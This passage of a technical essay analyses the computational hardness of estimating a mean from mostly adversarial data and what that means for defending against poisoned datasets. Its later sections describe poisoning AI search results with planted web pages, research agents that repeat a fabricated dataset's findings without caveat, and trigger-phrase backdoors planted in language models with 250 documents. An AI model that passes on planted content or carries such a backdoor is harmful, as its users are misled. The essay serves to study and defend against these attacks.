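Two further counterexamples use simpler algorithms, but their null distributions do not have independent entries. Buhai and colleagues constructed random symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues all lie between −1 and 0, and planted matrices with one eigenvalue slightly above 0. Computing the largest eigenvalue distinguishes the two kinds of matrices, even with noise, yet polynomials of degree up to about n^(1/3) fail.

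This was surprising because researchers often say that polynomials of degree about log n capture spectral methods. Those polynomials approximate the largest eigenvalue well enough only if it exceeds the others by a constant factor. Wein explains that, for problems covered by Hopkins's conjecture, the required noise would erase a smaller gap. A spectral method might therefore improve the constant in the sample size for list-decoding, but this mechanism gives no reason to expect a smaller exponent.

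The other counterexample resembles list-decoding more closely, because the useful points are a small fraction of the data. Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026), in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, consider planted data in which a fraction α of the points lie on a line through the origin, or at the origin itself. In 10,000 dimensions, with α = 0.01 and about 920 samples, around nine points lie exactly at the origin. Under the null hypothesis none do, so an algorithm can detect the planted data by looking for such points.

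Low-degree polynomials fail to detect these points because the lengths of null samples vary so much. Each null sample is a Gaussian vector with standard deviation |λ| in every direction, where λ is drawn from N(0, 1) separately for each sample. Some null samples are very short, so a few points at the origin hardly change the averages. When α is a power of 1/n, the advantage can stay bounded up to a degree that is a power of n. In a related construction with points on a line, the two distributions have exactly the same moments up to order about √(log n/log log n).

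The algorithm for a line looks for two points in nearly the same or opposite directions. For a subspace of any fixed dimension d, it looks for d + 1 points that are nearly linearly dependent. This works even if someone moves every point by a small fraction of its length or replaces many planted samples with null ones. Jia and Vijayaraghavan conclude that low-degree polynomials do not capture algorithms that look for too many points in a small region.

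The same trick fails with the null distribution for list-decoding. In 10,000 dimensions, the squared length of a standard Gaussian vector has mean 10,000 and variance 20,000. If 1 per cent of the points were at the origin and the mean squared length stayed the same, the variance would be at least a million, which a low-degree polynomial would easily detect.

The list-decoding instance also has no crowded regions for an algorithm to find. The adversary's density is at most twice that of a standard Gaussian, and the clean points are as spread out as Gaussian noise. So any ball holds at most twice the share of the data that a ball of the same size around the origin holds under the null. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 5 contains on average less than one in 10¹³ of the points.

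The data also contain no small groups of nearly dependent points. If some combination of a few points were close to zero, the same combination of their projections perpendicular to v would be too. But these projections are exactly Gaussian, so such groups are no more common than in pure noise with one dimension fewer. Jia and Vijayaraghavan draw a similar contrast with non-Gaussian component analysis, where one direction is non-Gaussian and the rest are Gaussian. Their planted points are non-Gaussian in nearly every direction.

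The problem can still be easy if the adversary's distribution is badly chosen. When the adversary matches two moments and α = 0.01, the largest possible μ is 9.9. At that value, all the adversary's points have the same projection onto v, so they lie on one hyperplane. In 100 dimensions, 100 randomly chosen points all belong to the adversary with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. They then determine the hyperplane, which contains 99 per cent of the data, and its normal direction gives v. The chi-squared distance is infinite in this case, so the low-degree bound does not apply. The standard hard instance avoids this attack by spreading the adversary's points along v.

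### The record on natural problems

Researchers who defend the low-degree method point mainly to its record. Wein lists dozens of problems on which its predictions agree with the best known algorithms, including planted clique, community detection, sparse principal component analysis and non-Gaussian component analysis. For many of these problems, researchers have shown that low-degree polynomials succeed wherever efficient algorithms do. Wein particularly stresses these positive results because they show that the method can be used to identify easy problems as well as hard ones.

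Researchers have continued to use the low-degree method since the 2025 counterexample to the low-degree conjecture. Li (2026), in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, acknowledges the counterexample but still finds the method valuable, partly because it captures many of the best known algorithms. *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) also mentions that the conjecture was refuted and treats it as a heuristic. In October 2026, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* based a new hardness result on the SQ bound for hidden directions, which does not depend on the conjecture.

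Buhai and colleagues advise significant caution about relying on low-degree bounds alone for a new problem that few people have studied. Planted clique is a much older problem, and they consider the decades of failed attempts to find a better algorithm perhaps as strong as any other evidence of its hardness.

List-decoding lies in between. Its hard instance dates only from 2017, but it is a case of non-Gaussian component analysis, which researchers have studied since 2006 and used in many lower bounds. An efficient spectral algorithm solves the detection problem with about n^((k+1)/2) samples, which matches the predicted threshold. These facts, together with the instance's smoothness and symmetry, make the sample bound a credible prediction about all polynomial-time algorithms.

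A long, unsuccessful search for an efficient algorithm is weaker evidence that none exists than it used to be. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply integers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). David Harvey wrote in a note on the algorithm that month that researchers had widely believed n log n was the best possible. AI also helped refute the low-degree conjecture. Mao reached the final construction and the rank test in several rounds of discussion with GPT 5.6, and used GPT 6 to make the test faster. Better algorithms would not affect the theorems about restricted classes, but they could overturn the inference from those classes to all algorithms.

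### Reductions from other hard problems

A reduction from a problem that researchers believe is hard gives evidence about every type of algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet, but this evidence depends on the assumption that the starting problem is hard.

The reduction closest to list-decoding starts from planted clique. *Average-Case Lower Bounds for Learning Sparse Mixtures, Robust Estimation and Semirandom Adversaries* assumes that planted clique stays hard when the vertices come in groups and the clique has exactly one vertex in each group. The reduction turns such a graph into Gaussian data, then applies rotations designed to produce a robust estimation problem in which the mean has only s nonzero coordinates and the adversary controls a small fraction ε of the data. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem with far fewer than s² samples,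 even if the allowed error is of order √ε, much larger than the optimal order ε.

This result supports the SQ bound for the same problem and suggests that adversarial data can make estimation hard for all efficient algorithms. But it applies when the mean is sparse and the adversary corrupts a minority of the data. In list-decoding, the mean can have any number of nonzero coordinates and the adversary controls most of the data.

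The starting assumption also has a weakness. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) points out that planted clique is in some sense a noiseless problem, since every pair of vertices in the clique is connected. Even before the refutations, Hopkins's conjecture implied hardness only for a noisy version, in which the hidden group has unusually many edges but not all possible ones. The main evidence that planted clique is hard is therefore the long history of failed attempts to solve it.

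An algorithm can find a planted clique in quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)), so a polynomial-time reduction from planted clique cannot prove that another problem requires more than quasi-polynomial time. This would not be an obstacle for list-decoding when α = 1/n, because the known algorithm that achieves the optimal error also runs in quasi-polynomial time.

*How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?* (Hopkins and Li, 2019) starts from small-set expansion, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains a small set of vertices with few edges leaving it or whether every small set has many. The hypothesis that this problem is hard is related to the better-known unique games conjecture.

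Hopkins and Li study mean estimation when a small fraction ε of the data is corrupted. If the clean data have bounded fourth moments, an error of order ε^(3/4) is possible in principle. Without further assumptions, efficient algorithms achieve only order √ε. Ignoring constants, these errors are about 0.03 and 0.1 at ε = 0.01. To do better, existing methods have to certify that a dataset has small fourth moments in every direction. They show that doing this in general would solve the small-set expansion problem, even if many other moments of the data are well behaved.

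This does not prove that estimation itself is hard, because an algorithm might avoid the certification step. Hopkins and Li also give a direct reduction to mean estimation, but it starts from a nonstandard version of small-set expansion. The reduction assumes that removing a small fraction of the clean data cannot move the mean far, rather than assuming bounded moments.

Hopkins and Li also identify a case that SQ lower bounds cannot settle. With bounded moments, a simple SQ algorithm reaches the optimal error with polynomially many queries, but the known implementations take exponential time to process the answers. SQ bounds don't measure processing time, so they cannot show that this step is hard, though a reduction could.

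The certification problem is much easier for Gaussian data. Sum-of-squares programs can certify Gaussian moments, and the known list-decoding algorithms use this. The clean data in the small-set expansion reductions come from a graph's structure and are not Gaussian, so those hardness results do not carry over to list-decoding a Gaussian mean.

Reductions from lattice problems come closer to the hidden-direction instance. Cryptographers rely on these problems being hard in the worst case, and Wein cites a series of papers that use the same assumption to prove hardness in statistics. One reduction produces data that are Gaussian except along a hidden direction, where the points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers with some noise. Under the lattice assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the direction. LLL does not contradict this, because it needs much thinner layers.

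However, the layers do not fit the list-decoding problem, because they have very little data between them. In a list-decoding instance, the distribution along v must contain a Gaussian of variance 1 with weight α, which would fill the gaps.

There appears to be no known reduction from planted clique, small-set expansion or lattice problems to list-decoding a general Gaussian mean. Such a reduction would have to produce data that are exactly or very nearly Gaussian in every direction but one, with a smooth distribution in the remaining direction that includes the clean Gaussian. It would also have to preserve the dependence on the clean fraction α, because the claim to be proved is that the problem gets harder as α falls.

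## What the gap means for defending against poisoned data

The lower bounds suggest a limit on what a defender can do with a poisoned dataset, but only if several further claims hold. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The defender's task includes estimating the mean of a Gaussian.
2. The attacker controls most of the data, knows the clean distribution and coordinates the poison.
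3. A problem that defeats the restricted classes of algorithms also defeats every practical algorithm.
4. The dimension n and the clean fraction α lie where the extra cost is large.
5. An error in the mean does harm in whatever the defender uses it for.
6. Someone can pick the right candidate from the list.

If all six premises are true, the defender must either accept an error well above the optimum or use far more samples and time than the problem requires in principle. The last premise matters because a list is useless as a defence if nobody can choose from it, and a defender who cannot compute such a list loses nothing.

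### Which defences have to estimate a mean

Training a model usually means minimising an average loss over the data. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies the case where each data point supplies a convex loss function and only a fraction α of these functions are genuine. If each point x supplies the loss ½‖w − x‖², the w that minimises the average loss over the genuine points is their mean. A defence that works for every convex loss must therefore be able to estimate means.

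Lower bounds for Gaussian data can still matter when real data are not Gaussian, because a defence that guarantees a small error for a broad class of clean data must also achieve it on Gaussian data. The bounds only restrict guarantees better than an error of about α^(−1/2), which fast methods reach using only a bound on the covariance. At α = 0.01, a defender who can tolerate an error of 10 has no computational problem.

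The better objection is that many defences solve a different problem, with structure of its own. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider crowd workers who answer yes-or-no questions about a large set of items. Each worker reviews r random items. A fraction α of the workers are reliable and get each answer wrong with probability at most p, and the rest may collude. The learner also knows the true answers for a small random set of items. It can then recover nearly all the others if

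α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

If each worker gets ten items and the reliable workers make no mistakes, one reliable worker in 1,024 is just about enough. If the reliable workers are wrong 10 per cent of the time, about one worker in 357 must be reliable.

The method looks at each group of r items separately. There are 2^r possible sets of answers for the group, and the condition on α guarantees that the correct set gets more than a 1/2^r share of the reviews. At least one set has a share of 1/2^r or less, so the learner can rule it out. Combined with the verified answers, the sets ruled out across all groups leave few possibilities for the remaining items. At or below the threshold, the bad workers can make the reviews look uniformly random, so the dataset contains no information.

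The algorithm's running time is linear in the number of items if it can look up the reviews of any group quickly, but it needs at least about (number of items)^r workers, which is a billion for 1,000 items and r = 3. It also needs more verified answers than a slow method. For r = 3 and 10 per cent of the items wrong, it needs about 640 and the slow method about 69, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. This is also a trade-off between computation and clean data, but it is unrelated to hidden Gaussian directions. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) has a similar positive result for learning threshold functions when most workers are adversarial and the others make random mistakes.

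The problem can also be harder than mean estimation, as list-decodable regression is. Defenders have to work out case by case whether a real task is easier or harder.

### What the attack costs and what it requires

An attacker who knows the clean mean can produce the hard instance with little computation. The attacker centres its own points a distance μ from the clean mean and solves k + 1 linear equations once to shape their distribution. Because the construction of Diakonikolas and colleagues keeps the poison's density below twice a Gaussian density, a sampler can draw Gaussian points and discard about half of them. Each poisoned point takes on the order of n arithmetic operations.

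Detecting the poisoned data takes much more computation than generating it. In the earlier example with α = 0.01, μ = 5 and n = 10,000, a test that compared all pairs of points began to work at 3.3 million samples. At that size, the test makes five trillion comparisons, which take about 5 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, while the attacker needs a few times 10¹⁰ operations to generate all its points. If α is small enough for the attacker to match another moment, the attacker solves one more equation and the defender needs about √n times as many samples.

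A real attacker, though, is probably limited by how many poisoned points it can get into the dataset rather than by computation. For every clean point, it has to insert 99 poisoned ones at α = 0.01 and 999,999 at α = one in a million. Each poisoned point needs an account, a device or a web page that the defender accepts as a source.

The attacker also has to know the clean mean quite accurately. If it has seen only 2,500 clean points in the same 10,000-dimensional example, its estimate of the mean is off by about 2, nearly all of it perpendicular to the direction it is trying to hide. The moments then no longer cancel, and the data has a variance of about 1.12 in one direction. A direction with variance 1 + ℓ stands out from sampling noise once N exceeds roughly n/ℓ², so the defender needs about 700,000 samples here instead of 3.3 million. In the formal model the attacker sees every clean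 point. With 33,000 of them, its error is only 0.55, and the extra variance is too small to help the defender.

All of this concerns the worst poison an attacker could produce. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested something closer to ordinary poison. For each of 1,000 questions, they took ten web pages and gradually added 20 AI-written ones, until only a third of the pages were original. In one version, the added pages were fluent articles tuned for search engines. In the other, they contained deliberately wrong names and numbers.

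The fluent pages made up about 80 per cent of the top ten results, but the answers stayed about as accurate as before, because these pages were correct more often than the originals (67 per cent against 52). A ranker that used a small language model gave the misleading pages fewer than one in 1,000 of the top places. A standard keyword ranker gave them 19 per cent, but the model that wrote the answers hardly ever cited them, and accuracy fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. So an adversarial majority can be easy to handle if nobody designed it to get past the filter. Yu and colleagues note that they did not simulate expert attackers.

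### Where the cost is large enough to matter

The previous section gave a credible prediction, but not a proof, that hardness in restricted models extends to every practical algorithm. Even if the prediction is right, "hard" means a power of n for any fixed α, and a defender may have the resources to handle a small power.

The gap also requires the clean fraction to be small. The exact limit on μ for two matched moments exceeds the reference value for the optimal error only if less than about a fifth of the data is clean. The factor of two lost between list-decoding and testing lowers this threshold to about 3.5 per cent. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, a third of the pages were original, so these bounds would not establish a gap for such a mixture even if its contents were Gaussian.

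The gap is a problem only if the dataset has enough clean points to reach the optimal error but fewer samples than the lower bound for efficient methods. For n = 1,000, ignoring constants as before, the range is about 11,000 to a million samples at α = 0.01, and 36 million to a trillion at α = 10⁻⁶.

The defender can sometimes choose the dimension. If it keeps 20 of 1,000 features and the attacker chose its hidden direction at random, a displacement of 5 shrinks to about 0.7 in the remaining features. This doesn't help a defender who needs all 1,000, so whether to drop features depends on what the mean will be used for.

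### When an error in the mean does harm

Suppose the defender uses the data only to compute one score w·x, where w is a known unit vector. An attacker who wants to distort the score most has to shift the mean along w. But the defender knows w, so it can project the data onto w and list-decode in one dimension, which is easy. An attacker who picks a random direction in 1,000 dimensions stays hidden, but with μ = 5 it typically moves the score by only 0.16.

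Having many scores only slightly changes this. In the example with α = 0.01 and μ = 5, about 3,000 samples are enough to check a million known directions one by one. The attack can be both hidden and harmful only if far more directions matter than anyone could check, which is the case when the defender uses the distance from the estimated mean.

A filter might measure how far each new point in 1,000 dimensions lies from the estimated mean, with a cut-off that would accept 95 per cent of genuine points if the mean were exact. An error of 3 in the estimate, about the optimum for α = 0.01, reduces that rate only to about 92 per cent. With an error of 10, which an efficient covariance method might give, the rate falls to about 30 per cent, so the filter fails.

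For other uses both errors are too large. Two Gaussians whose means are 3 apart overlap by only 13 per cent. Chen and colleagues note more generally that, as α shrinks, even with the optimal error the best candidate on a short list describes a distribution that has almost no overlap with the true one. An optimal list-decoder would therefore be of little use to someone who wanted to generate realistic new data from the estimate, and they would lose little by not having one.

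### Choosing from the list

A defender can use a few trusted points to pick a candidate. Charikar and colleagues use the term "semi-verified learning" for combining a small checked dataset with a large untrusted one.

A simple rule is to average the trusted points and take the candidate nearest to the average. This works although the average itself may be far from the mean. Write ε for the error of the best candidate and D for the error of the one that the rule chooses. Comparing two candidates' distances from the average only involves the noise along the line between them. If this noise is at most η, the chosen candidate can beat the best one only if

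D² ≤ ε² + 2η(D + ε),

which simplifies to D ≤ ε + 2η. The noise in all the other directions has no effect.

If n = 1,000 and the best of the 100 candidates on the list has error 3, then with ten trusted points η is at most about 1.04 with 95 per cent probability. The chosen candidate is then within 5.1 of the true mean, while the average of the ten points would be off by about 10. With 100 trusted points, the bound on the chosen candidate's error falls to 3.7. It cannot fall below 3, because the rule must choose from the list.

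The longer lists of Chen and colleagues avoid this limit. Choosing a candidate from such a list takes on the order of log²(1/α)/ε⁴ trusted points, regardless of the dimension. With α = 0.01, ε = 1 and the constants set to 1, this is about 21 points, whereas averaging alone would take 1,000. But the list would have more than a billion candidates, and the number of untrusted samples needed contains a factor of about n²¹.

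Charikar and colleagues also make the reverse argument. If k trusted points would solve a problem, a defender without them can draw about (1/α)^k random groups of k points from the untrusted data and solve the problem once for each group. At least one group is likely to be entirely clean. With α = 0.01, this takes about 100 groups for k = 1, but about 10²¹⁸ for k = 109.

### Buying clean data instead of computation

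A defender with enough trusted points can ignore the rest of the data. The average of M trusted points has squared error n/M, so for n = 1,000 the defender needs 109 trusted points when α is 0.01 and 36 when α is one in a million, as in the earlier comparison.

If the trusted points must come from the poisoned dataset, someone must check about 1/α points to find each clean one. The table compares this with the number of samples an efficient algorithm would need according to the lower bound, again without constants.

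| For n = 1,000 | α = 0.01 | α = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal error | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Trusted points whose average matches it | 109 | 36 |
| Points to check to find them | 10,900 | 36 million |
| Samples for an efficient algorithm | 1 million | 1 trillion |

At one minute per point, checking 10,900 points takes about 180 hours, or a month's work for one person. That seems a reasonable amount of work for a dataset of any importance, and it avoids the question of computational hardness. Checking 36 million points would take around 300 working years. A source of clean data that the attacker can't reach is far better in both cases, because the defender then needs only the 109 or 36 points.

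A small number of trusted points can be as accurate as the fast algorithms. Averaging ten of them gives an error of 10, the same as a covariance method at α = 0.01. A single trusted point has an error of about 32, roughly the same as a method based on fourth moments when α is one in a million. A covariance method has an error of 1,000 at that α.

The advantage of trusted data grows with the dimension n, because the number of trusted points is proportional to n, while the sample size in the lower bound grows like n² at α = 0.01. With a million dimensions, the defender would have to check about 11 million points, while an efficient algorithm would need a trillion samples.

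If checking is the only defence, the checker's error rate on poisoned points has to be well below α for most of the surviving points to be clean. For example, if a checker passes every clean point but also one poisoned point in 100, only half of the points that pass are clean at α = 0.01, and only one in 10,000 is clean at α = one in a million.

A much cruder check is still useful as a first step. Removing only 90 per cent of the poison raises the clean fraction from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and at that level the lower bounds give no evidence that efficient methods do worse than the optimum. If the check favours some clean points over others, though, the clean points that remain will have the wrong mean even without an attacker.

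### Where most of the data are bad

The theoretical papers, including the one on regression by Diakonikolas and colleagues, usually give crowdsourcing as their example, but Meister and Valiant's result shows how different crowdsourcing can be from estimating a Gaussian mean.

Federated learning is closer to the majority-adversarial setting. Many devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server, which averages them. An attacker with enough fake devices could supply most of the updates, and the server would then have to estimate a mean from mostly adversarial data. But the dimension of this problem is the number of parameters, which is usually far larger than the number of devices. With a million parameters and 1,000 updates, of which 100 are clean, the average of the clean ones is off by 100 times the noise in a single coordinate. This error would remain even if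 the server could identify the clean updates, so the lack of data would be a bigger problem than the lack of a fast algorithm.

Often the defender also knows something about its sources. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study data in which each point has its own known probability of corruption. For clean data inside a ball of radius R, the best possible squared error is of order

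R² · min over t of (1/N(t) + t²),

where N(t) is the number of points whose corruption probability is at most t. Take 100 points that are certainly clean, 10,000 with a 5 per cent chance of corruption and a million with a 90 per cent chance. The first 100 alone give 0.01, and adding the 10,000 gives 0.0026. Adding the million would raise it to about 0.81, so the defender should throw them away. Knowing where the bad data come from can make the adversarial majority irrelevant.

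The clearest recent evidence of bad majorities comes from narrow topics with few honest web pages. AI search tools retrieve a handful of pages and write an answer from them, so whoever publishes most of the pages on a topic can supply most of the evidence. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* describes how the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page ranking technology journalists by hot-dog eating. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini accepted his claim to be a champion. In an interview with Scientific American, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain cites a study of questions about the best product of some kind, in which ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post ranking that company first in about 44 per cent of cases.

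Liu, Hong and colleagues measured this more systematically in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026). They invented a concept with no presence on the web, posted about it through ordinary accounts and put questions to ten AI search platforms. Eight of the ten cited the posts within seven days. They also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The firm published 13 posts, and one platform cited a page from the campaign within an hour. This was a single purchase, and Liu and colleagues do not claim the method can reliably change arbitrary answers.

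In these tests the clean fraction was zero, because there are no honest pages about an invented concept. No list-decoder can help there, however much computation it has. The right response is to say that there is no reliable information, which a defender can only do by judging the sources.

The number of planted pages also mattered less than their location. On other topics with little competition, Liu and colleagues found that one article on a site that a platform already tended to cite had more effect than 20 similar posts elsewhere. Forty posts on their own blog went uncited for a week. The theory treats all points alike, so the share of poisoned points determines the harm, but in AI search the choice of sources can matter more than that share.

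*Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests of chatbot answers about the US elections. ChatGPT cited a single AI-built website, controlled by one person, in 22 per cent of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 per cent. These figures measure the site's influence and do not show that the answers were wrong, but that influence came from one site rather than a large number of pages.

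The evidence for large-scale flooding is mixed. According to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, a network of about 150 websites called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media and similar sources. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots echoed the network's narratives a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed both the size of the effect and its cause in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. In two cities, they put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to four chatbots. Only 5 per cent of the responses repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to an article by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

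Alyukov and colleagues think that chatbots cite such sites because better sources are missing, rather than because anyone has successfully manipulated the models. Both explanations could hold if attackers look for the gaps. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting "data voids", searches that return few results from legitimate sources. Either way, bad pages are the majority only where there are hardly any good ones, so publishing a few reliable pages on the topic may help more than a better algorithm.

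AI agents that do research can have the same problem with very little poison. In the experiments of *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), a single fabricated dataset, supported only by an unsubstantiated description file, competed with an existing dataset. In 49.56 per cent of runs, the agent's final write-up contained the false findings without caveat. Fabrications that contradicted a hypothesis worked about as well as ones that exaggerated it. With so few datasets to compare, there was no high-dimensional signal to find, and the agent's difficulty was judging where each dataset came from.

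None of these cases clearly falls in the range where the computational gap would matter. In each, either there was too little honest data or the defender's real weakness was its choice of sources. The gap is more likely to matter for a large dataset of numerical features that anyone can contribute to, where perhaps one contribution in 100 is honest and the attacker has studied the honest ones.

### Poisoning with a tiny share of the data

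The best-known recent result on data poisoning concerns the opposite extreme, where very little of the data is poisoned. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included a few poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, but with 100 the attack failed.

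For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text, or about 420,000 tokens (pieces of words) out of 260 billion. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the smaller datasets used to fine-tune a model after its main training.

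The lower bounds for majority-adversarial data don't apply to this attack, which poisons only a very small share of the data. At that share, a robust estimate of a Gaussian mean would be off by only about two millionths of a standard deviation. A backdoor does damage without moving any average much, because it changes the model's behaviour only on inputs that contain the trigger, which ordinary tests never include. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a different kind of backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, but the speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in.
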